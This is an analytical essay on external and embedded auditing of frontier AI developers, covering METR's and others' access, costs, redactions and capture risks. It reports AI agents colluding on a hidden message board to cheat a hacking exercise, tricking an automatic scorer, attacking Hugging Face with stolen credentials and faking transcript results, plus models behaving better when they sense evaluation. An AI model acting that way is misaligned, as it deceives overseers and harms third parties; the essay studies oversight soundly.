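Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the fullest case for putting evaluators inside the company instead of having them test its models from their own offices. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But a developer's staff may use a model internally long before then, and a model with bad aims could do damage at that stage, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures,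 such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the OpenAI attacks, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is still good. It implies that the resource gap includes information as well as money, because no amount of money would let an outsider test a model that the company hasn't told anyone about.

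### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give METR this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with Anthropic equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto over the assessments, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

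Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners. Its other evaluators, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. Two months later the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a particular task:

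- Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also expects to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception and manipulation.
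- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it does little to help the public check on OpenAI.

The table compares three of the arrangements, using the terms that the companies and evaluators have announced.

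| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and records of earlier runs |
| Publication | Risk assessments, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
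| What the company may redact | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The OpenAI agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything beyond the agreed list. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment.

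Apollo's staff may speak freely only with OpenAI employees the company has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

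The rules on conversations could significantly limit what Apollo learns and publishes. If an engineer told Apollo's team that OpenAI had switched off a monitoring system for a month, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it some other way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo would be allowed to say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. But an engineer who knows that the company will hear about the conversation may decide not to talk to Apollo at all.

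Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the arrangement. Soon afterward, in early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

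OpenAI may also get some say over when reports are published. In September it released principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense if the report describes a weakness that hackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify if the report finds that managers ignored a warning.

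None of these evaluators has a legal right to stay. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full findings, but it belongs to the organisation under examination. The pilots end on their own, so OpenAI could drop an evaluator that annoyed it by not arranging another. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027 but hasn't settled the details.

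Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks people should welcome OpenAI's pilots because they are voluntary, but still hold the company to Altman's original promise. This is fair, since even a narrow pilot lets outsiders examine training records and unreleased models that few of them have seen.

### What METR has found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times, so its record gives some idea of what an evaluator with deep access can produce.

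In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little danger of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR saw non-public material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic's report does not adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described. METR had apparently got Anthropic to correct the report without having any power to order changes.

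METR published a more important review on 20 October, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mostly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If METR is correct, the reassurance will weaken as the models become more capable, unless the safeguards improve too.

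METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider with only the published report would have overrated it.

The review came out five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so the six people now in the company's offices probably contributed little to it. The review does show that a small nonprofit with access to confidential material can find faults in a much richer company's safety case and publish them. But METR wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Better access doesn't solve that problem, because nobody yet has a reliable way to test for misalignment.

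In its next assessment, in November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the increase, though METR was very unsure about AI's share. Anthropic broadly agreed.

The assessment also caught a small discrepancy that only someone who had read both the public and private versions of the report could have noticed. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a true figure that could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested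 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help rival developers move faster. It did let METR list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

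Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies had held back anything important to its conclusions. The speed of a company's research is more commercially sensitive, and it is close to what regulators would need to know to enforce a slowdown.

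On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business and trade committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Unlike a private examiner, a bank examiner works for the government, so when the examiner finds something alarming, the government already has the evidence and doesn't have to ask the bank for it. But bank examiners seldom publish their findings, and METR does. A public agency for AI might know more than METR and tell the public less. A government body bound to secrecy could receive METR's full reports while METR continued to publish the redacted versions. This would let the government see Anthropic's secrets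 without revealing them to its rivals.

### The danger of getting too close

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei was "extremely naive" about what the work requires. Chiodo worries that evaluators who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will come to see the employees as friends and then find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

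Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR was too close to the company even before anyone went to work inside it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the conflict-of-interest rules for financial auditors. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted.

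METR's reviews are some evidence against a serious case of capture. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have called its risk report far from adequate. But friendship could have subtler effects. An evaluator might accept an explanation too quickly, or not think to ask about a decision that everyone in the office considers sensible. The published reviews can't rule this out, since nobody can see which questions METR didn't ask. Most of them also predate the new arrangement, and Chiodo worries about what happens after months of sharing an office.

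Chiodo also says that auditors need "access to people, primarily", because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Von Arx agrees that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. So the contact that makes embedded evaluators useful may also make them sympathetic to the company. OpenAI's approved lists reduce this contact but let the company control what evaluators hear. Replacing the team regularly might be a better remedy, though it requires more trained evaluators.

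Cultural capture is a weaker argument for public examiners than it may seem, because a government examiner with a desk in the company's offices would also go for drinks with its staff and might hope for a job there later. The advantage of public examiners is that their employer doesn't need the company's permission to continue the work.

Critics also object to the redactions. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right to hold things back in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, even though Amodei ruled out removing a finding because it was unfavourable. A company could follow that rule and still remove the evidence that makes an unfavourable finding convincing. Anthropic replies that some of this information would help malicious actors or competitors, and that letting evaluators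 see it gives the public a better-informed judgement. Publishing the details of a weapons test, for example, would indeed be reckless. The argument is less persuasive for figures on how fast a company's research is going, because disclosing them may mainly harm the company.

The models may complicate the work. According to Krywko, Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. The researchers varied only the user's apparent identity, and the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average. Newer models no longer show in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user.

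An evaluator working from an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Chiodo would address this by sampling what models do when they don't detect that they are being watched, which is easier from inside the company. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that sampling is enough, because it doesn't help evaluators anticipate new problems.

### Too few people and no legal power

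Six people is a small team for examining a company like Anthropic. Chiodo thinks an audit team should mirror the developer's team role by role, because a team can't audit a job that none of its members understands. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the task. The hundreds of public employees in Stein and colleagues' proposal would cover a whole industry, but even divided among about five companies, they would come to far more than six each.

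More money is becoming available for evaluation. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year from each, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most demanding audit of one developer would cost several million dollars a year. But much of this money would come from the company that the evaluators examine or from its consultancy partner. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

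Extra staff would not give METR any authority. Gyges's most serious complaint is that METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take back. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, it could say so publicly, but it couldn't make Anthropic stop using it. Gyges finds the comparison with bank supervision so misleading that it looks like "an attempt to evade oversight".

The accusation about motives is hard to prove, and Amodei's later proposals count somewhat against it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, called for legislation that would include embedded evaluators, compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Someone who wanted to avoid oversight would have little reason to ask for a law. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should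 regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. His proposal could therefore benefit the company even if it is sincere.

The criticism that METR lacks power is right whatever Amodei's motives are. The evaluators themselves claim less for their role than some of the people who rely on them do. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Transluce warns that embedded assessments cannot replace other kinds of public oversight.

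### The Assure Act

In December 2026 California legislators proposed the Assure Act, which would require independent safety auditors to be embedded in the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The bill would go well beyond SB 813 and AB 1405, under which audits are voluntary.

A legal requirement would answer part of Gyges's objection, since a company could no longer end the arrangement altogether. But if the developer may choose its auditor, it can still replace a strict team with a friendlier one, as it can under the Illinois law. Even with an examiner in the building, stopping a dangerous project would require an official who receives the examiner's full findings and has the authority to give the company orders, as a bank regulator does.

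A law would also need enough people to carry it out. Placing six evaluators at each of about five frontier developers would take about 30 people, which existing organisations could probably supply. Teams that matched every role at the developer, as Chiodo wants, would need many times that number. Many people with the right skills already work for the companies they would have to examine.

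## How large the resource gap is, and how far it limits an audit

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outsiders later spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to understand what the agents had done and why. This was the only external investigation, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* The investigation is a good case for measuring the resource gap because we know the team's size, the terms it worked under and part of the cost.

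### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Greenblatt was working under contract to METR, and also published a summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI had given the agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent must break into a program and capture a secret code. On 8 July one agent decided that its exercise had no legitimate solution and set up a message board in a storage system that other agents could reach. About 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and within hours they had a method that worked on any exercise. They worried that an automatic scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. About 700 of them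 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

Three people learned a great deal in six days, largely because of the access OpenAI gave them. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and could talk to staff. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient, according to passages of METR's full report quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Greenblatt called the arrangement "an excellent precedent".

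The terms were still narrow. The team could address only seven questions agreed in advance, it could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Greenblatt says the agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were any good. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, but OpenAI has said in a conference presentation that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

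More money would have removed few of these limits. A team of thirty with a $50 million budget would have faced the same seven questions and the same missing model. It could have read more transcripts by hand and might have noticed things that three people missed, but it could not have found out what happened in May.

OpenAI's right to redact seems to have mattered less than the audit's limited scope. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. But a company has little need to redact findings on questions it never allowed auditors to investigate. One commenter on LessWrong complained that the team could not examine whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, how it arose, or what the agents would have done in slightly different circumstances.

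To answer the last of these questions, an investigator would normally rerun the model with small changes to the task. METR wants outside experts to be able to do this and to analyse the training data after serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it also meant that nobody outside the company could test OpenAI's explanation of the incident against the model that did most of the damage.

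Legal power was probably the most important thing METR's investigators lacked, and donors cannot supply it. The investigators had no legal right of access, so OpenAI could have turned them away and METR could only have complained. Goyal and colleagues say that the breach did not even trigger California's incident-reporting rules, which cover a narrow class of events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk outside a test.

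### What a thorough study would cost

METR estimated that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, at OpenAI's customer prices. OpenAI covered this cost. That amount alone is about what Brundage and colleagues expected an entire audit at their lowest level to cost.

In October 2026 METR put the cost of a rigorous two-month study at over $10 million. That is a lot for a nonprofit and very little for a frontier developer. Anthropic's share offering in November raised about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The calculation is simple:

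$10,000,000 ÷ $81,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00012, or about 0.012 percent.

The study would cost just over one cent for every $100 that investors paid for the new shares. A company doesn't raise $81 billion every year, so the table compares the same $10 million with several other sums.

| Sum | Amount | $10 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, first quarter of 2026 | $130.65 billion | 0.008% |
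| Anthropic's share offering, November 2026 | $81 billion | 0.012% |
| Annual revenue above which Illinois requires an audit | $500 million | 2% |
| Budget of the US Federal Trade Commission, 2023 | $430 million | 2.3% |
| Funding commitments METR raised in six months of 2026 | $71 million | 14% |

The four companies in the first row together spent $10 million about every ten minutes. The Illinois figure better represents the hardest case, a developer barely large enough to need an audit. Two percent of revenue is a noticeable expense, but such a company could pay it.

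METR's $71 million would pay for seven such studies if it spent nothing on anything else. It plans to spend the money on other work, including research into what AI systems can do unaided and tests of the tools developers use to monitor them. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants deep investigations of only the worst. Studying all 44 at $10 million each would cost $440 million, more than the FTC's whole budget for 2023.

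Brundage and colleagues expected their most demanding audit to cost several million dollars a year, which also looks low next to METR's estimate. At METR's rate, a year of uninterrupted study would cost over $60 million for one developer and $300 million for five. The two estimates are for different kinds of work, and nobody has carried out either, so the actual cost could be far from both. But $60 million is less than a tenth of a percent of what Anthropic raised, so developers can afford thorough audits even if the higher estimate is right.

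AI Now is therefore right about the size of the gap, but the gap matters only when the auditor has to pay for the audit. A rigorous study costs perhaps $10 million. Auditors can seldom raise that much, but the developer could easily afford it.

Some evaluators already fill part of the gap with model access and credits from developers. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it says on its website that developers have given it access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It accepts API credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Running its own model presumably costs a developer less than the price it charges, so it can give credits cheaply.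 Credits solve a real problem for a small evaluator, but an evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still be unable to do its work without the developer's help. Whether that dependence compromises its judgement is a separate question from whether it has enough resources.

### The argument that access matters more

Well before 2026, many researchers thought access was the main constraint on audits. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the fullest case for this view. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside testers of the leading companies' private models could only query them and read the answers, with some limited documentation.

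Casper and colleagues argue that this leaves an auditor with problems that extra queries don't fix. There are so many possible inputs that the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and any ordinary set of tests can miss rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately, so when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a filter is blocking the request. And a developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

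With white-box access, the auditor can search for failures much more efficiently by using the model's gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change the output. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, source code and internal test results. An auditor can use much of this material even on a small budget.

Companies worry that giving auditors more access will lead to more leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run any analysis on a model through a controlled interface without being able to copy the weights. They also suggest secure research sites and legal agreements like those in other audited industries. When lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs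 and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Their paper surveys techniques and doesn't measure how much audits improve with more access. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which benefits when developers open their models to evaluators. But METR's later work gives the argument some support. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one METR employee and one from Redwood had successfully done the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks. A much larger team with access only to the public chatbot could not have tested those systems at all.

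In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They criticised Anthropic's evidence on misalignment. Anthropic had a right to veto the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

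For its November review of another part of the same risk report, METR also had extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The November reviewers could use other evidence to reach their own estimate, while the October reviewers could mostly just judge whether Anthropic had argued well from its evidence. The reviews cover different risks, so the comparison is only suggestive, and the lightweight October review still produced the harsher criticism.

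### When data or computing power can replace access

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested how an auditor's results change with three resources: access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries the auditor may make) and computing power. If a developer refuses one of these, an auditor might be able to make up for it with more of another.

They replaced the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied the probe's access (what it could see), its number of queries and its size, and recorded the best performance from each combination. Then they looked for combinations that performed equally well. If a probe with little access and many queries did as well as one with deep access and few queries, an auditor could exchange one resource for the other. If no number of extra queries made up for limited access, the auditor needed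 deeper access.

One task was to measure unfairness in a classifier, a model that sorts cases into two groups, such as applicants to interview and applicants to reject. The quantity to estimate was the difference between the model's average predictions for two groups of people:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, making some deliberately fairer than others, and measured how far the probe's estimates were from the true gaps. Data and computing power improved the estimates more than access did.

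Suppose, for example, that a hiring tool recommends 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women, a gap of 15 percentage points. An auditor who submits 50 applications from each group gets an estimate of the gap with a standard error of about 10 points, too large to rule out chance. With 5,000 applications from each group, the standard error falls to about 1 point, and the auditor can be confident that the gap is real without looking inside the tool. More money for queries would solve this auditor's problem, and so would a rule requiring the company to provide them free.

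In another task, the auditor had to catch a developer that cheats by reporting its classifier's response to a different case from the one the auditor asked about. A lender might hide discrimination this way, by answering a question about a black applicant with the model's output for a similar white applicant. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers to measure how well the probe separated honest responses from manipulated ones.

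In this case, access to the model's internal data was decisive. Classifiers of this kind process an input in successive layers, and the early layers helped the probe most, probably because they still contain detailed information about the input, which reveals that it doesn't match the question. The final answer is often just "yes" or "no", so a false one looks the same as a true one. An auditor can't overcome this by asking more questions if the developer can give a false answer to each. The auditor would also need assurance that the internal data come from the real model, since a company willing to forge answers might forge those data too.

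The remaining task was to detect lies told by four large language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, but access to more layers added little. Extra queries and a larger probe helped modestly. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lies they had not been trained to detect, deeper access did not always help, but a larger probe still did.

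These results suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over access. A company afraid of losing its secrets might give an auditor access to one layer instead of the whole model, or offer many free queries for a fairness audit. The results also support the view that the right amount of access depends on the audit. An auditor of a screening tool for landlords may need money more than access, while an auditor who suspects a developer of lying needs access that a grant can't replace.

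The experiment was very different from an audit of a frontier developer. Two of the tasks used small classifiers, and the third used open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The largest probe had only 200,000 parameters, so the computing power involved cost far less than the $400,000 of tokens that METR used. Goyal and colleagues also trained the probes on the right answers, which a real auditor would still be trying to find. They point out that a better method might achieve more with the same resources. They didn't vary staff, time, documents or logs, which mattered most in the Hugging Face investigation, although they say that researchers could extend the method to documents and logs.

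Greater access to a model usually helps auditors detect deception, but how much it helps seems to depend on the method and the kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only an API did not. In another study they cite, white-box methods of detecting deception were only slightly better than black-box ones.

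### Too few experts and too little time

Even a well-funded auditor with full access needs people skilled enough to use it. Chiodo advises that an audit team should match the developer's team role by role. That would require people who can build frontier models, and developers can outbid evaluators for nearly all of them. For now, the same few organisations keep supplying the staff. METR and Redwood provided both the Hugging Face investigators and the pair who attacked OpenAI's monitoring. Money would help to train and keep more people, but not within the few months it takes for a new model to replace the last one.

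Developers also limit auditors' time by deciding how long they may stay. According to METR, its pilot assessment of the agents that four frontier developers use internally had a one-month window, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. That is little time to assess four of the largest technology projects in the world. A company that wanted to appear careful could behave carefully for a month, and an honest company's most serious problems might occur after the window closed.

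In the Hugging Face case, an investigator who sees only one week can describe the attack but can't tell whether it was an isolated event or the latest stage of something that had been going on since the spring. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. That would shorten the periods when no outsider is watching, but it would also turn an occasional expense into a permanent one.

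An auditor's lack of money can reduce its access by weakening its security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer has a fair reason to hesitate before giving secrets to an organisation that foreign spies could attack more easily than the developer itself. An evaluator with more money can buy better protection and then ask for more access.

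Technology may make it cheaper for auditors to protect sensitive material. AVERI has used an "enclave", a protected computing environment where an auditor can work on such material without taking it away. Carly Tryens, writing on AVERI's site, describes it as a "technology-enabled middle ground" between sharing everything and sharing nothing, MINT reports. Tryens complains that audit rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them. If the enclave works at scale, the secrets would stay where they were, so a small evaluator would not need the defences of a large company.

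### Models that can tell when someone is testing them

An auditor with more money and better access could still get the wrong answer if the model behaves well only during the audit. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a system that can deceive and can recognise a test might appear harmless in the test and act differently once in use. Transluce's study of models that adapt to the user's apparent identity found a milder version of this problem. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

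Repeating the same test does little good here, since the model can recognise it every time. A more realistic test might fool the model, but developers and evaluators would have to keep making tests more realistic as models got better at recognising them. Apollo wants white-box access so that evaluators can look for signs of recognition that the model doesn't write down. They could also use "steering", which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs, for example to suppress its recognition of the test and see whether it then behaves worse. An outsider probably couldn't do this through an API.

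It isn't clear that white-box methods are good enough either. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written a month after the Hugging Face report, Ajeya Cotra calls the science of measuring whether people might lose control of AI "nascent". Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. There are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore thinks that much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

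This problem differs from the resource gap that AI Now complained about, because developers don't have a reliable test either. OpenAI has far more money, people and computers than METR, and its agents still ran a message board for weeks. A developer can know much more than an auditor about what its models have done and yet be nearly as uncertain about what they would do in new conditions. More funding for auditors would help if it paid for research on better tests. But it would not let even the best-equipped auditor certify today that a model has no hidden aims, and an honest auditor may have to report that it can't tell.

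Some audits are useful despite the shortage of methods. Auditors can check whether a company monitors its agents, whether the monitoring catches staged attacks, and whether managers respond to warnings. METR's staff found faults in monitoring at two developers without first determining the models' goals. These checks reduce the damage a deceptive model could do, and they depend more on access and skilled labour than on research breakthroughs.

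### Whether AI tools make auditing cheaper

AI may also do some of the auditing. Three people could not have carefully read 1,300 long transcripts in the six days OpenAI allowed, so the Hugging Face team relied heavily on OpenAI's models to search and summarise them. The $400,000 of tokens comes to about $300 per transcript, though the team also used tokens for other analysis.

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this reading, and it had itself taken a minor part in the incident, accounting for roughly 5 percent of the activity according to Greenblatt. METR noticed that its AI helpers could be too lenient towards the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it an innocent-looking description. The helper that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. When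 METR asked another helper to check, it replied that the write-up might have made the behaviour look *more* worrying than it was, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

METR did not see either helper lie outright and had no specific evidence that either had played down the deception on purpose. But even an unintentional mistake is a problem when a helper is an auditor's main source of information. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that the method would fail badly if the models were cooperating against their overseers. They also asked whether the team could have used a rival company's model instead. That would give some protection against shared sympathies between the models, but OpenAI would have had to share its internal transcripts with a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would avoid this, although it might be worse at reading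 the transcripts.

The agents had also interfered with the record in more than 96 transcripts, over 7 percent of the total, by making it appear that a command had produced a result it had not. The examples the investigators saw were obvious trials, and they saw no agent succeed in altering the original logs for that week. As agents improve, though, auditors may have to put more of their effort into verifying that a transcript is genuine before a human or AI reads it. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems.

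AI tools lower the cost of reading each transcript, but an audit may not get cheaper, because AI also produces more transcripts to read. If a developer runs ten times as many agents next year and the auditor's tools cost a tenth as much to run, the auditor will need the same computing budget as before and more people to check for what the tools missed.

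## Whether an auditor can be paid without being captured

Auditors can do little without money, and the companies they audit have more of it than anyone else in the field. But a company that pays its auditor can also stop paying, so an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to go easy on the company. The auditor may eventually serve the company's interests instead of the public's, which critics call capture.

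Anthropic has admitted that its own arrangements have this problem. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), the company announced in September 2026 that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic listed independence among its requirements for evaluators, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially.

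Accenture has many clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's fees more easily than a small evaluator could. But Anthropic describes Accenture as helping businesses and governments deploy AI. If much of that work uses Anthropic's models, Accenture has a second reason to stay on good terms with the company. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it sold Enron both audits and consulting.

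### How opinion shopping works

A company can get a favourable audit even if every auditor is honest, by choosing the one most likely to give a good verdict. This is called opinion shopping.

Suppose a developer's model has a serious fault, and any competent auditor has an 80 percent chance of finding it. A developer that hires one auditor has a 20 percent chance of a clean report. If the developer can quietly try five auditors and publish only the report it likes best, the chance that at least one of them misses the fault is

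1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.67.

The developer now has a two-in-three chance of a clean report, although all five auditors did equally good work. This assumes they make mistakes independently. If they all used the same tests, they would tend to miss the same faults, and the developer would gain less by shopping among them.

In practice a company rarely needs to buy five audits, because auditors acquire reputations. The process goes roughly like this:

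1. Auditors differ in how strict they are. They can differ a lot over AI, because nobody has agreed what counts as a pass. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, ask whether a system should pass at 50 percent, 80 percent or 81 percent.
2. The company learns who is lenient from past reports, or by asking candidates how they would handle a difficult case.
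3. It hires a lenient auditor and doesn't have to explain why.
4. The lenient auditor wins business from stricter ones, which then have to relax too. They may also cut their prices by testing less, since a client who only wants a certificate doesn't mind.

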